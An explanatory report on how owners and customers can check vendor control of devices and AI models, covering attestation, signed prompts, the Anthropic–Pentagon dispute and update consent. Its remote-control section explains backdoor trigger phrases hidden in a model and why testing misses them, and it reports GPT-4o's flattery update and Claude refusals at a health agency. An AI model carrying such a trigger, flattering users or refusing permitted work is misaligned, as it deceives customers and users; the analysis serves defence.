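Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known use of attestation for server-side AI. It handles requests too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple publishes that software for outsiders to examine within 90 days of logging it. It designed the servers so that its engineers cannot log in remotely, even during a breakdown. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for an insider to send one person's requests to a tampered server.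 In October 2024 Apple released tools for running the server software on a Mac and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Apple's system is much more restrictive than Energize Lab's cloud. A stranger who redirected an iPhone to another server would receive data that the server could not decrypt. An engineer could not log in to edit one customer's settings. An Apple executive who wanted to change the server software would have to put the new version in the log, where outside researchers could eventually examine it.

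However, the check runs in the phone's own software, which Apple also writes and updates, so it protects users from an untrustworthy server more than from an untrustworthy phone. It identifies software but does not show that the software is good. Ninety days is also a long time if nobody notices a problem before publication.

Most of all, the scheme relies on hardware that the server's operator may have in its own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors by reading the traffic to their memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attack requires physical access, which the company that owns the server has and a remote intruder does not. Apple uses its own chips and has said that an outside observer monitors part of its process for admitting servers to the system, a precaution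 against this weakness.

Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Apple and Google control the phones, the servers and much of the software. A toy company that rents its model cannot do the same without its supplier's help, and none of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offers that help.

### Signing the model, the prompt and the settings

The ordinary tools work well for models that run on the device. Ana's robot can check the signature on a new wake-phrase detector before loading it, and a G1 humanoid can do the same for an image-recognition model, just as they do for firmware. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing and checking models. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.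 The user's computer repeats the hashing before it loads the model, so it can detect a change to any file. The chip company NVIDIA has been signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed copies at every stage of development as the most promising defence against model swaps, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one they have trained. However, they consider poisoned training data a more important route, and signatures do not help there because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

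Replicate, a company that hosts models on its servers, identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A toy company that tests a model in January can record the hash and request the same version in June. Abraham and Bucknall write that the toy company can then verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical. That seems too strong if the toy company sees only the model's answers, because it must then trust the host to run the version it requested. It could check the hash itself if it could download the file, and attestation would let the server prove which version it is running. Still, a host that substitutes another model under a fixed hash breaks an explicit promise, while a host that updates the model behind a name such as deepseek-chat does not.

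These safeguards usually don't cover system prompts and settings. The OpenSSF tool signs whatever is in the folder, but the prompt that gives Ana's robot its character is normally in the vendor's database, so it goes unsigned. There is no technical reason to leave prompts and settings out. The Update Framework handles a single text file in the same way as a large program, and Moran notes that the IETF's design can deliver configuration data as well as firmware. A vendor could sign its prompt, filter settings and routing rules, number the versions, and enter each one in a public log.

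Ana's robot can't check the prompt's signature because it never sees the prompt, which the server adds after the question arrives. The robot could store the signed prompt, a few kilobytes of text, and send it with each question. But the server could still add a sentence of its own, so the robot would also need attestation that the server's software adds nothing.

Owners like to personalise their robots, so prompts, unlike most firmware, may differ in every household. If every entry in the log is unique, nobody can tell from it who has been singled out. The vendor would have to split the prompt into a common part, which is identical for everybody and entered in the log, and a personal part, which only the owner can edit. The vendor would then have to put the lozenge line in the common part, where anyone who reads it can find the line, or get Ana's approval.

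Memories change after every conversation, so no committee of key holders could sign them, but the robot could sign each note as it was made. If the software running the model ignored notes without a valid signature, a stranger with access to the database could delete Ana's memories but not invent any. Azdoufal could not have made the toy treat as true that the Earth was flat just by writing to its database. He might have managed it by talking to the robot, but that is slower and requires being in the room.

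Abraham and Bucknall suggest a less technical measure, which is to require the company to record and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a prompt, filter, routing rule or similar component. This would be much easier to introduce than attestation, but it relies on the company to report its own changes.

### Sessions, switches and working offline

Some of the most useful protections need no new cryptography. The value of a promise like Yarbo's, to let support engineers in only with the user's authorisation, depends on whether the vendor's server or the robot enforces it. An employee who controls the server can bypass a permission check that runs there, but to bypass one that runs on the robot, the employee would first have to get a changed version of its firmware signed.

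In a strong version, Ana presses a button on the robot itself. The robot then creates a single-use credential that expires after half an hour, keeps a light on while the engineer is connected, and keeps a record of the engineer's actions that she can read. An approval button in the phone app is weaker if the app's messages pass through the vendor's server, because the server could forge her approval. The time limit addresses the most common failure, which is people forgetting to end access.

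Giving each device its own credentials prevents one stolen credential from opening every device, which is what happened with the Hookii mower. The credentials must also be independent of each other. Yarbo wrote in May 2026 that it planned to derive each robot's password from the device's identity. Yarbo's serial numbers follow a pattern, so the passwords could be guessed unless the calculation also included a secret, and anyone who obtained that secret could work out every password. It is safer for each robot to create its own key when it first starts and send the vendor only the public half. Servers also have to check which device a credential belongs to, which DJI's servers failed to do.

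A physical switch in the microphones' power line works whatever software is running, because software cannot close a broken circuit. The emergency stop on Yarbo's mower relied partly on software, so a remote command could release it. A microphone switch protects Ana only while the microphones are off. When she turns them on to ask about her throat, the robot can deceive her just as it could before.

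A device can't be changed remotely while it is offline. A mower can cut grass without the internet if its maker allows it, and Yarbo told customers in May that keeping their robots offline would not affect their warranty or service. It sensibly asked them to connect briefly for the security update, because a device that never connects keeps its flaws. Ana's robot is a harder case because its chat model is too big to run on the robot. The hobbyist whose servers run a similar robot has shown one solution, a small model on a home computer. Fewer outsiders can then reach the robot's model, but the owner has to administer the system, and the hobbyist's warnings about unprotected connections show how much can go wrong.

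### Which measure stops whom

A rogue employee has legitimate access to some of the vendor's systems, but ideally not to all of them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, so for practical purposes they count as the vendor rather than as rogue employees.

A vendor acting under a government order has the same technical powers as one acting for itself, but it may be forbidden to tell anyone. The measures that help either involve people the order does not reach, such as a key holder in another country, or make secrecy impossible, such as building a robot to refuse unlogged updates. The table treats each measure separately and assumes that engineers have implemented it properly.

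| Measure | Intruder | Rogue employee | Vendor itself | Compelled vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked start-up and signed updates | Blocks forged firmware unless the key is stolen | Blocks anyone who cannot get a file signed | No restraint | No restraint |
| Refusal of old versions | Blocks flawed old firmware | Blocks flawed old firmware | No restraint | No restraint |
| Two-of-three signing | Requires two thefts | Requires an accomplice or a second theft | Restrains it only if outsiders hold two keys | Restrains it only if two keys are beyond the order's reach |
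| Public log with independent witnesses | Exposes a forged update afterwards | Exposes an unofficial update afterwards | Exposes special builds if someone is watching | Exposes special builds unless the order also covers the witnesses |
| Attested servers with published software | Blocks altered server software | Blocks altered server software | Exposes changes, but physical access and control of the device's own software remain | As for the vendor itself |
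| Signed models, prompts and settings | Blocks swapped files where something checks them | Blocks anyone who cannot get a file signed | No restraint without a log | No restraint without a log |
| Owner-approved sessions enforced by the device | Blocks uninvited logins | Blocks uninvited logins | Weak, since an update can remove the rule | Weak, since an update can remove the rule |
| Separate credentials for each device | Limits a theft to one device | Helps only if the employee cannot reach the whole set | No restraint | No restraint |
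| Physical microphone switch | Works while off | Works while off | Works while off, if the circuit is honest | Works while off, if the circuit is honest |
| Offline mode | Removes the remote route until the device reconnects | Removes the remote route until the device reconnects | Removes the remote route, if the device really stays offline | Removes the remote route, if the device really stays offline |

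## Can a vendor prove that it has no remote control?

Several of the measures described so far stop a thief or a rogue employee but not the vendor, so a careful customer will want to know whether the vendor has kept a way in. Asking the vendor is not enough. While the tunnel on Makris's mower was running, Yarbo told him that he had exclusive control of the mower, and an honest company would have said the same. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, litigated this question in two federal courts, leaving a much better record than any dispute over a consumer product.

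### What the Pentagon feared and what Anthropic answered

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has run Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 3 March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its contracts.

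Two weeks later, the Pentagon's lawyers told a California court they feared that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology", or alter its model's behaviour before or during military operations, if it felt that its red lines were being crossed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Under Secretary Emil Michael had already described Claude in a memorandum as a black box in the hands of a hostile party. Explaining this later, he said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and that the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission at the time.

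People can find this worrying without suspecting a plot. Anthropic has strong views on how customers should use its product, and it has the skill to change that product. A model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation does the same damage whatever the motive.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April, states that a model deployed inside a secure government system is static. It says that Anthropic's staff cannot log in to change or stop the model, and that there is "no back door or remote kill switch". It also says that the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model, and can influence its behaviour only before it goes into operation. The brief adds that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing in public.

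The two sides partly meant different things by "no remote control". The phrase can mean that the vendor cannot reach a copy that is already running, that it cannot secretly add a change to the next version, or that it put no hidden behaviour in the product before delivery. Good evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another.

### Reaching a running copy

A customer can check this claim fairly well, because it depends on the model's surroundings, which the customer may control. If the model runs on a network with no outside connection, the vendor has no way to send it a command. The customer can list the connections, record every login, and disconnect the network from outside to see whether the model keeps working. Leaving it disconnected for a few months would also expose a product that shuts down after too long without contact from its maker, as some products with licence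 checks do.

Anthropic's evidence consisted largely of sworn declarations by its own staff. On their own, these would be worth little more than Yarbo's assurance, apart from the penalties for lying to a court. The Pentagon's failure to contradict Anthropic is stronger evidence than any such declaration, because the Pentagon controls access to the systems in question and had every reason to dispute the claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government gave up its best argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His declaration of 24 March discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers later wrote that live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

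The claim applies only to the copies on the Pentagon's systems, not to the Claude that Anthropic runs on its own servers, where the company made the changes to Claude Code that annoyed users that same spring. It also doesn't rule out Anthropic employees working on a deployed model. The company says its security-cleared engineers get access only if the Pentagon grants it, and work under the Pentagon's supervision.

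Isolation also leaves a gap specific to AI. A closed network keeps out commands, but a language model still processes text from elsewhere. If someone trained the model to misbehave when given a certain phrase, that phrase could arrive in an ordinary report. Isolation therefore fully protects the customer only if nobody planted such a trigger beforehand.

### Slipping a change into the next version

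Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model the way a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into use, and the California court found it undisputed that the Pentagon decides when to start using it. The Pentagon could also compare hashes to confirm that the file it is running is the one it approved. This is good evidence that the model does not change without the Pentagon's consent.

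But the Pentagon can consent to an update without knowing what it changes. When a company patches ordinary software, an inspector with the source code can compare the two versions line by line and examine only the differences. Comparing the weights of two models produces a huge list of changed numbers without showing which ones matter, so each new model has to be tested from the beginning. The customer can avoid the problem by keeping the old version, but will then fall behind.

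The California court accepted that many defence suppliers could try to add unwanted functions through updates without being detected. The judge, Rita Lin, fairly argued from this that Anthropic was no more dangerous than the others. The same point also means that the Pentagon's concern about updates was real, even if Anthropic was an odd supplier to single out.

### Behaviour placed there before delivery

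Nobody disputes that Anthropic trains its models in advance to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into such refusals while using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. By contrast, the California court found that the ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

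A customer can test a refusal it knows about and negotiate over it, but hidden behaviour is much harder to test or negotiate over. The Pentagon's evaluators give each model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The Pentagon offered the court no evidence that this testing was inadequate, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering, which is decent evidence against crude sabotage.

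If evaluators send 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind of work the model will do, and get no bad answers, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 answers in 10,000 are bad. This is because, if the true rate of bad answers were p, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. That limit still allows up to about 300 bad answers in a million requests.

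The calculation assumes that test prompts resemble those used in service, but a saboteur would make sure that they didn't. If the model misbehaves only after reading one particular sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible sequences, and a million random guesses would have about one chance in a billion billion of finding the right one. Testers can do better than guess at random, but the person who chose the phrase will always know more about it than they do.

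Inspecting the weights would not reveal the phrase either. Records of the training data and who had access to it would be more useful, but they come from the developer, whose honesty is in question.

### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so.

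The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had hinted at this during the argument on 19 May, when Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they read the law as depending "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

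By then the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

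Neither court found that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude. The majority in Washington asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that the fear was correct. Under that approach, a supplier could prove that it has no access to a running copy and still lose just because it made the product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses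 this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### Nvidia's chips in China

China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion about hardware on 31 July 2025, when it summoned the US company Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The alleged risks included the possibility of tracking the chips or shutting them down remotely, but the regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such features, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Yarbo's shared password supports that argument.

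US proposals gave China some grounds for suspicion. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Representative Bill Foster supported location checks and also wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper export licence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks too. None of these proposals was law when Nvidia issued its denial. In December 2025 the company described monitoring software that data-centre operators could choose to install, and Reuters reported that it could help estimate a chip's location.

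A location check need not include a shut-off. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can slow the reply but cannot make it faster than light allows. The check shows roughly where the chip is but gives the server no control over it. Foster's idea would have added a shut-off, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether a company that had built the location check might later have to build that too.

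Nvidia's denial could at most describe the chips as sold. Their drivers and firmware would keep changing, and a future law might dictate what the updates contained.

### Why absence is harder to prove

Makris proved that Yarbo had remote access to its mowers by driving one onto Hollister's chest. That one demonstration was enough, and anyone with the same access could have repeated it. No such demonstration could prove that Nvidia's H20 had no remote shut-off. Nvidia would have had to account for tens of billions of transistors and all the software that runs on them, and then convince China that the chips examined were the same as the ones it had bought.

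A narrower claim is easier to prove. A customer can test in an afternoon whether a model runs with the network cable unplugged, but the claim that there is no backdoor covers every possible mechanism, including ones nobody has thought of. The Pentagon made the most progress with the claim about running copies because it could restate that claim as facts about its own systems.

### What a household lacks

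Ana has none of the Pentagon's control over the surroundings.

| The vendor's claim | What the Pentagon had | What Ana has |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot reach a running copy | Secure government systems, where the customer decides who logs in | A model on the vendor's own server |
| It cannot slip a change into the next version | Testing and approval before each replacement | No notice of server changes, and no way to decline firmware |
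| It placed no hidden behaviour there | Evaluators with realistic tasks and earlier results to compare | A few questions she can replay |

Ana's vendor could not truthfully make the first claim about her robot. Attestation and public logs could partly make up for that, but the vendor would have to build them.

Ana also lacks bargaining power. She would get a reply from customer support, while the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, enough to get a customer's questions a good deal of attention. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, the lawsuit produced sworn declarations and internal emails, and a judge compared the declarations with the emails.

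A consumer organisation could do some of the Pentagon's work for thousands of households by buying a few robots and testing them. The results would apply to Ana's robot only if it ran the same software, and the organisation would learn little about a server that can treat each account differently.

So she should ask the vendor for smaller promises that she can check herself. If the vendor says the robot's timer and alarm work without the internet, she can switch off her router and try them. If it says new firmware installs only when she presses a button, she can ignore the next update and see whether the robot restarts with new features anyway. Neither test can rule out a hidden channel, but failing either one would show that the vendor's claim was false, as Makris showed with Yarbo.

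## When has the owner agreed to a change?

Consent to a change depends on whether the owner understood it and could reasonably have refused it. If Ana's robot really waits for her to press a button before it installs new firmware, pressing the button is a kind of consent. That consent is weak if the screen offers only "improvements and bug fixes", because she can't tell whether the vendor has repaired the Wi-Fi or changed what the microphones do. It is weaker still if the robot won't talk until she presses the button.

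Most vendors get their customers' agreement much earlier, when the customer accepts the terms of service. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*, buyers of its smart glasses give the company permission to install updates. Meta's supplemental terms also reserve the right to change, suspend, disable or remove any feature. Meta promises to notify customers before most changes to the terms, and treats continued use as acceptance of the new terms, but it makes no similar promise about changes to features. A court might well enforce such a clause, but an owner's acceptance of it is almost no evidence that she wanted a particular change. She accepted the clause before anyone had designed the change, and her acceptance would have covered the opposite change equally well.

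### Meta's glasses and the people in front of them

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that blinks while the wearer takes photos or videos. From the second generation on, the camera does not work while something blocks the light. Some owners found ways around this. TechSpot's *Meta will disable your smart glasses' camera* describes a man who charged $100 to remove the light.

In July 2026 Meta announced an update that also disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light (Meta, 2026). Owners could not decline the update. Kuo (2026) reports in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* that on 27 August Meta extended the check to the whole recording, so covering the light after the camera had started would no longer get around it.

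Capelouto (2026), in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, reports that Meta had disabled the cameras of thousands of users by 1 September. The company gave no exact number, but Alex Himel, its vice president of wearables, estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1% of all glasses sold. Customers bought 7 million pairs in 2025, 0.1% of which would be 7,000.

These owners had accepted Meta's terms, which forbid customers to obscure or modify any feature that signals to others that the product is recording. The rule is specific and easy to understand, and someone who pays to have the recording light drilled out presumably knows what it is for. The terms also allow Meta to restrict or disable the use of its products by customers who, in its judgement, have clearly, seriously or repeatedly breached them.

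The better justification for the update is to protect strangers, whether or not the owners accepted it. PetaPixel's *If Users Conceal the Recording Light on Smart Glasses* (2026) describes how a man filmed a British woman named Oonagh without her knowledge while asking for her phone number. The video got at least a million views on TikTok and many abusive comments. She had no contract with Meta and no chance to refuse. An owner's wishes should normally decide changes that affect only her household, but they count for much less when the device is pointed at strangers.

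Meta still had to decide which owners to penalise, and its detection could be wrong. A light might break in a fall, and someone might buy a used pair without knowing that the previous owner had drilled the light. Some blind people use the glasses to read menus and would lose far more than a hobbyist if the camera stopped working. An owner who has covered the light can get the camera back by uncovering it, but Meta's published answers describe no way for an owner whose light is broken to do so. The update would be easier to defend if the company repaired lights at a fair price and let people appeal.

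### Owners who tried to refuse

Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* describes an engineer, Harishankar, who noticed that his iLife A11 robot vacuum was constantly sending logs to its manufacturer. He blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not start. Technicians at the service centre found nothing wrong, but it failed again within days each time he got it back. The centre eventually refused to take it because the warranty had expired. Harishankar then took the vacuum apart and found a command in its logs, recorded at the moment it had stopped working. When he reversed the command, the vacuum started.

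This is Harishankar's account alone, and the article includes no reply from iLife. The vacuum repeatedly failed at home and nowhere else, which suggests a link with the blocked servers. The failures are equally consistent with an employee shutting it off and with an automatic rule that disables any vacuum that stops reporting, and Harishankar left both possibilities open. Either way, he lost the use of a $300 vacuum after refusing to share data, and he says nobody had told him that it would stop working if he refused. He later ran it without iLife's servers, using his own hardware and scripts, so it could clean the floor without sending iLife anything.

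Google's Chrome browser gives users a better way to refuse, if they know about it. Chrome is a program rather than a device, but it stores an AI model, Gemini Nano, on the owner's computer for tasks such as detecting scams. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome never asked permission and downloaded the file again if the user deleted it. Engadget's reporter for *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* deleted the file from a Mac and saw it return several minutes later. A colleague's laptop didn't have the file, so Chrome had not installed it on every computer.

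Google replied that the model had been available since 2024, that it supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that it uninstalls itself when a computer runs short of resources. Google added that since February users had been getting a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads. Engadget noted that Hanff appeared to have missed this setting. Google's arguments have some force, since scam detection most helps people who would never think to install it. But users have to know about the model before they can look for the setting. Chrome also treated the file's deletion as a fault to repair, though most people who delete a file want it gone.

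The setting lets users have whichever model is current or none at all, but they can't choose a version. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the first download usually starts when software, such as the code on a web page, first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Chrome then checks for a newer model every time it starts, downloads it in the background and switches to it without interruption. When Ellis (2025) asked in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control* whether people could choose a version, Thomas Steiner of Google answered that users "won't know when an update has happened" and cannot keep an older model.

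That Privacy Guy also reported that the text beside the setting used to say the models run "without sending your data to Google servers", and that a later version of Chrome dropped those words. Hanff thinks the assurance was false, was about to become false, or was one that Google's lawyers did not want to defend. Google may have had a more innocent reason, because websites can also use the model and their owners decide what happens to the text afterwards. Hanff's evidence doesn't show that Google collected anything, but it does show a problem with consent, since some people may have left the model on because of the wording Google removed.

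### Losing a companion

Owners can also lose something they care about even when the device still works. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed erotic role play soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users felt that their companion had become a different, colder character.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied users' reactions to the update in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt that the update had broken their companion's identity were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less than the old one. Experiments supported the link. Users of AI companions also reported feeling closer to them than to their best human friend. These self-reports came from people who had chosen such an app, so they are weak evidence about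 the average owner of a talking device. Luka, Replika's maker, later restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February 2023, which suggests that it could have offered them a choice from the start.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In May it admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected only a subtle change, and that some of its testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Few people would want a vendor to ask every user before undoing such a mistake.

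In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on the same day. User protests led it to restore GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Huiqian Lai, who analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest, found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o and others had become attached to it as a companion. The loss of choice itself also angered people and helped turn private complaints into a campaign. Because the posts came from that campaign, they can't show how common these feelings were among all users.

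OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that may have meant hundreds of thousands of people. But no company can run every old model forever, and by then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Strong attachment to a model is a good reason to give users enough warning and a copy of their conversations, but a poor reason to keep the model unchanged, because the behaviour that attracts some users may harm them or others.

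### Should updates be compulsory?

Security is the best argument for changing a device without asking its owner. An owner who ignores a patch also puts other people at risk, because intruders use hijacked machines to attack them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and disrupted hospitals across England. People are slow to patch. In a 2015 study of ten common desktop programs, Antonio Nappa and colleagues reported that typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch by the time attack code for a flaw appeared. DJI avoided this delay by repairing its vacuums automatically.

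This argument covers security fixes, but vendors can bundle other changes into the same update, and an owner who must accept the whole package can't refuse them. The obvious remedy is to deliver the two separately. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new functions where technically feasible. It also requires automatic security updates to be on by default where appropriate, with an easy way to opt out.

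Automatic updates also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Vendors can limit the damage by updating a small share of devices first and watching for problems. This works well for crashes, but it might not reveal that a robot had become more flattering.

Owners can have good reasons to refuse a change. They paid for the device as it was, they know what they use it for, and some have reason to distrust the vendor, as Yarbo's customers did when its updates restored a password that every mower shared. But refusing a security fix can also put other people at risk, since an intruder could drive a flawed mower into a neighbour. That risk is much less of a concern if the owner keeps the mower offline. A vendor could therefore fairly ask anyone who refuses a security fix to disconnect the device, provided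 the device keeps every function that doesn't need a server.

This choice would be hard on Ana, because her robot can't hold a conversation offline. But most unpatched devices probably belong to people who never got round to updating, not people who decided against it. Installing updates automatically, with a way to opt out, gets those devices patched and still lets owners refuse.

### Notice of everything, or of nothing

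A vendor that wants to be open still has to decide what to tell people about an update. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine what happens when someone can't understand why an updated system answers the same question differently. Hatherley had earlier coined the term "update opacity" with expert users such as doctors in mind. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading without their noticing.

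Ana has learned over a year that her robot never recommends brands, so when it names a lozenge one day, she may take the recommendation more seriously. If the vendor has silently added the lozenge line, her past experience has misled her.

Telling her about every change would not help much either. If her household had ten connected devices, each with five components that change every two months, she would get 25 notices a month and would soon stop reading them, including the one about lozenges. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that information can be useless to the person who needs it because it is buried in technical documents, written for someone else, or too long to read in the time available. A doctor in an emergency can't stop to study update notes. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject halting all updates, since a system that never changes gradually becomes less suited to the conditions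 it works in. Ana's robot, for example, would go on giving old medical advice.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance and telling each group of people about the changes that matter for their own use of the system. The EU's AI Act has its own threshold, "substantial modification", which can require the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again. Ferrario and Hatherley consider this too coarse, because many changes that the law allows without a new assessment still affect how much a user should rely on the answers. The difficulty is who sets the thresholds, since a vendor that earns money from lozenges has a reason to consider the lozenge line unimportant.

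### Three triggers and one line about lozenges

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would make disclosure less dependent on the vendor's judgement. The table applies them to the lozenge line.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do | Does the lozenge line set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the system refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | No |
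| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update its documentation | Probably not |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | Yes |

The drift trigger misses the line because it measures the average change. If the set contains 1,000 prompts and five are about sore throats, the line can alter at most about 0.5% of the answers. A 2% threshold would not catch that, and one low enough to catch it might go off constantly because of ordinary variation. Abraham and Bucknall offer their own thresholds only as illustrations. They also expect some companies to tune their systems to the test prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

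The component trigger works because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A company could still satisfy a loosely written rule by logging only "system prompt revised, 3 March", so the rule would have to require the log to include the new wording. A false note in Ana's memory might set off none of the triggers, because the vendor would be editing her data, not its components.

Researchers, journalists and regulators would read such a log, but Ana almost certainly would not. She needs a direct message when a change affects advice she relies on, or when somebody has paid for that advice.

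### What European consumer law requires

Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 applies to traders who supply digital content or digital services over a period of time. A trader may change them by more than is necessary to keep them in line with the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The trader must also inform the consumer clearly and may not charge extra.

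If the change makes the service worse for her in more than a minor way, the trader must also tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. She does not have this right if the trader lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. The directive's recitals list examples of valid reasons for a change, such as adapting the service to a new technical environment or to more users. A clause that lets a company change anything in the name of improvement may be too vague to count as a valid reason.

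However, Article 19 generally does not cover software sold as part of a device. Directive 2019/770 excludes digital content and services that are built into or connected with goods, that the goods need to perform their functions, and that come with the goods under the sales contract. Directive 2019/771, on the sale of goods, covers these instead, even if another company supplies them. In cases of doubt, the law presumes that the software is part of the sale. Ana's robot needs its voice service to do its job, and she got the service by buying the robot, so both probably fall under Directive 2019/771.

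Directive 2019/771 has no equivalent of Article 19. It requires the seller to provide the updates, including security updates, that keep the product in line with the contract, and its recitals leave consumers free to decide whether to install them. If Ana ignores an update after a proper warning, the seller is not liable for faults caused solely by the missing update. She has little chance to decide if her robot installs firmware without asking, and none if the vendor replaces a model on its server.

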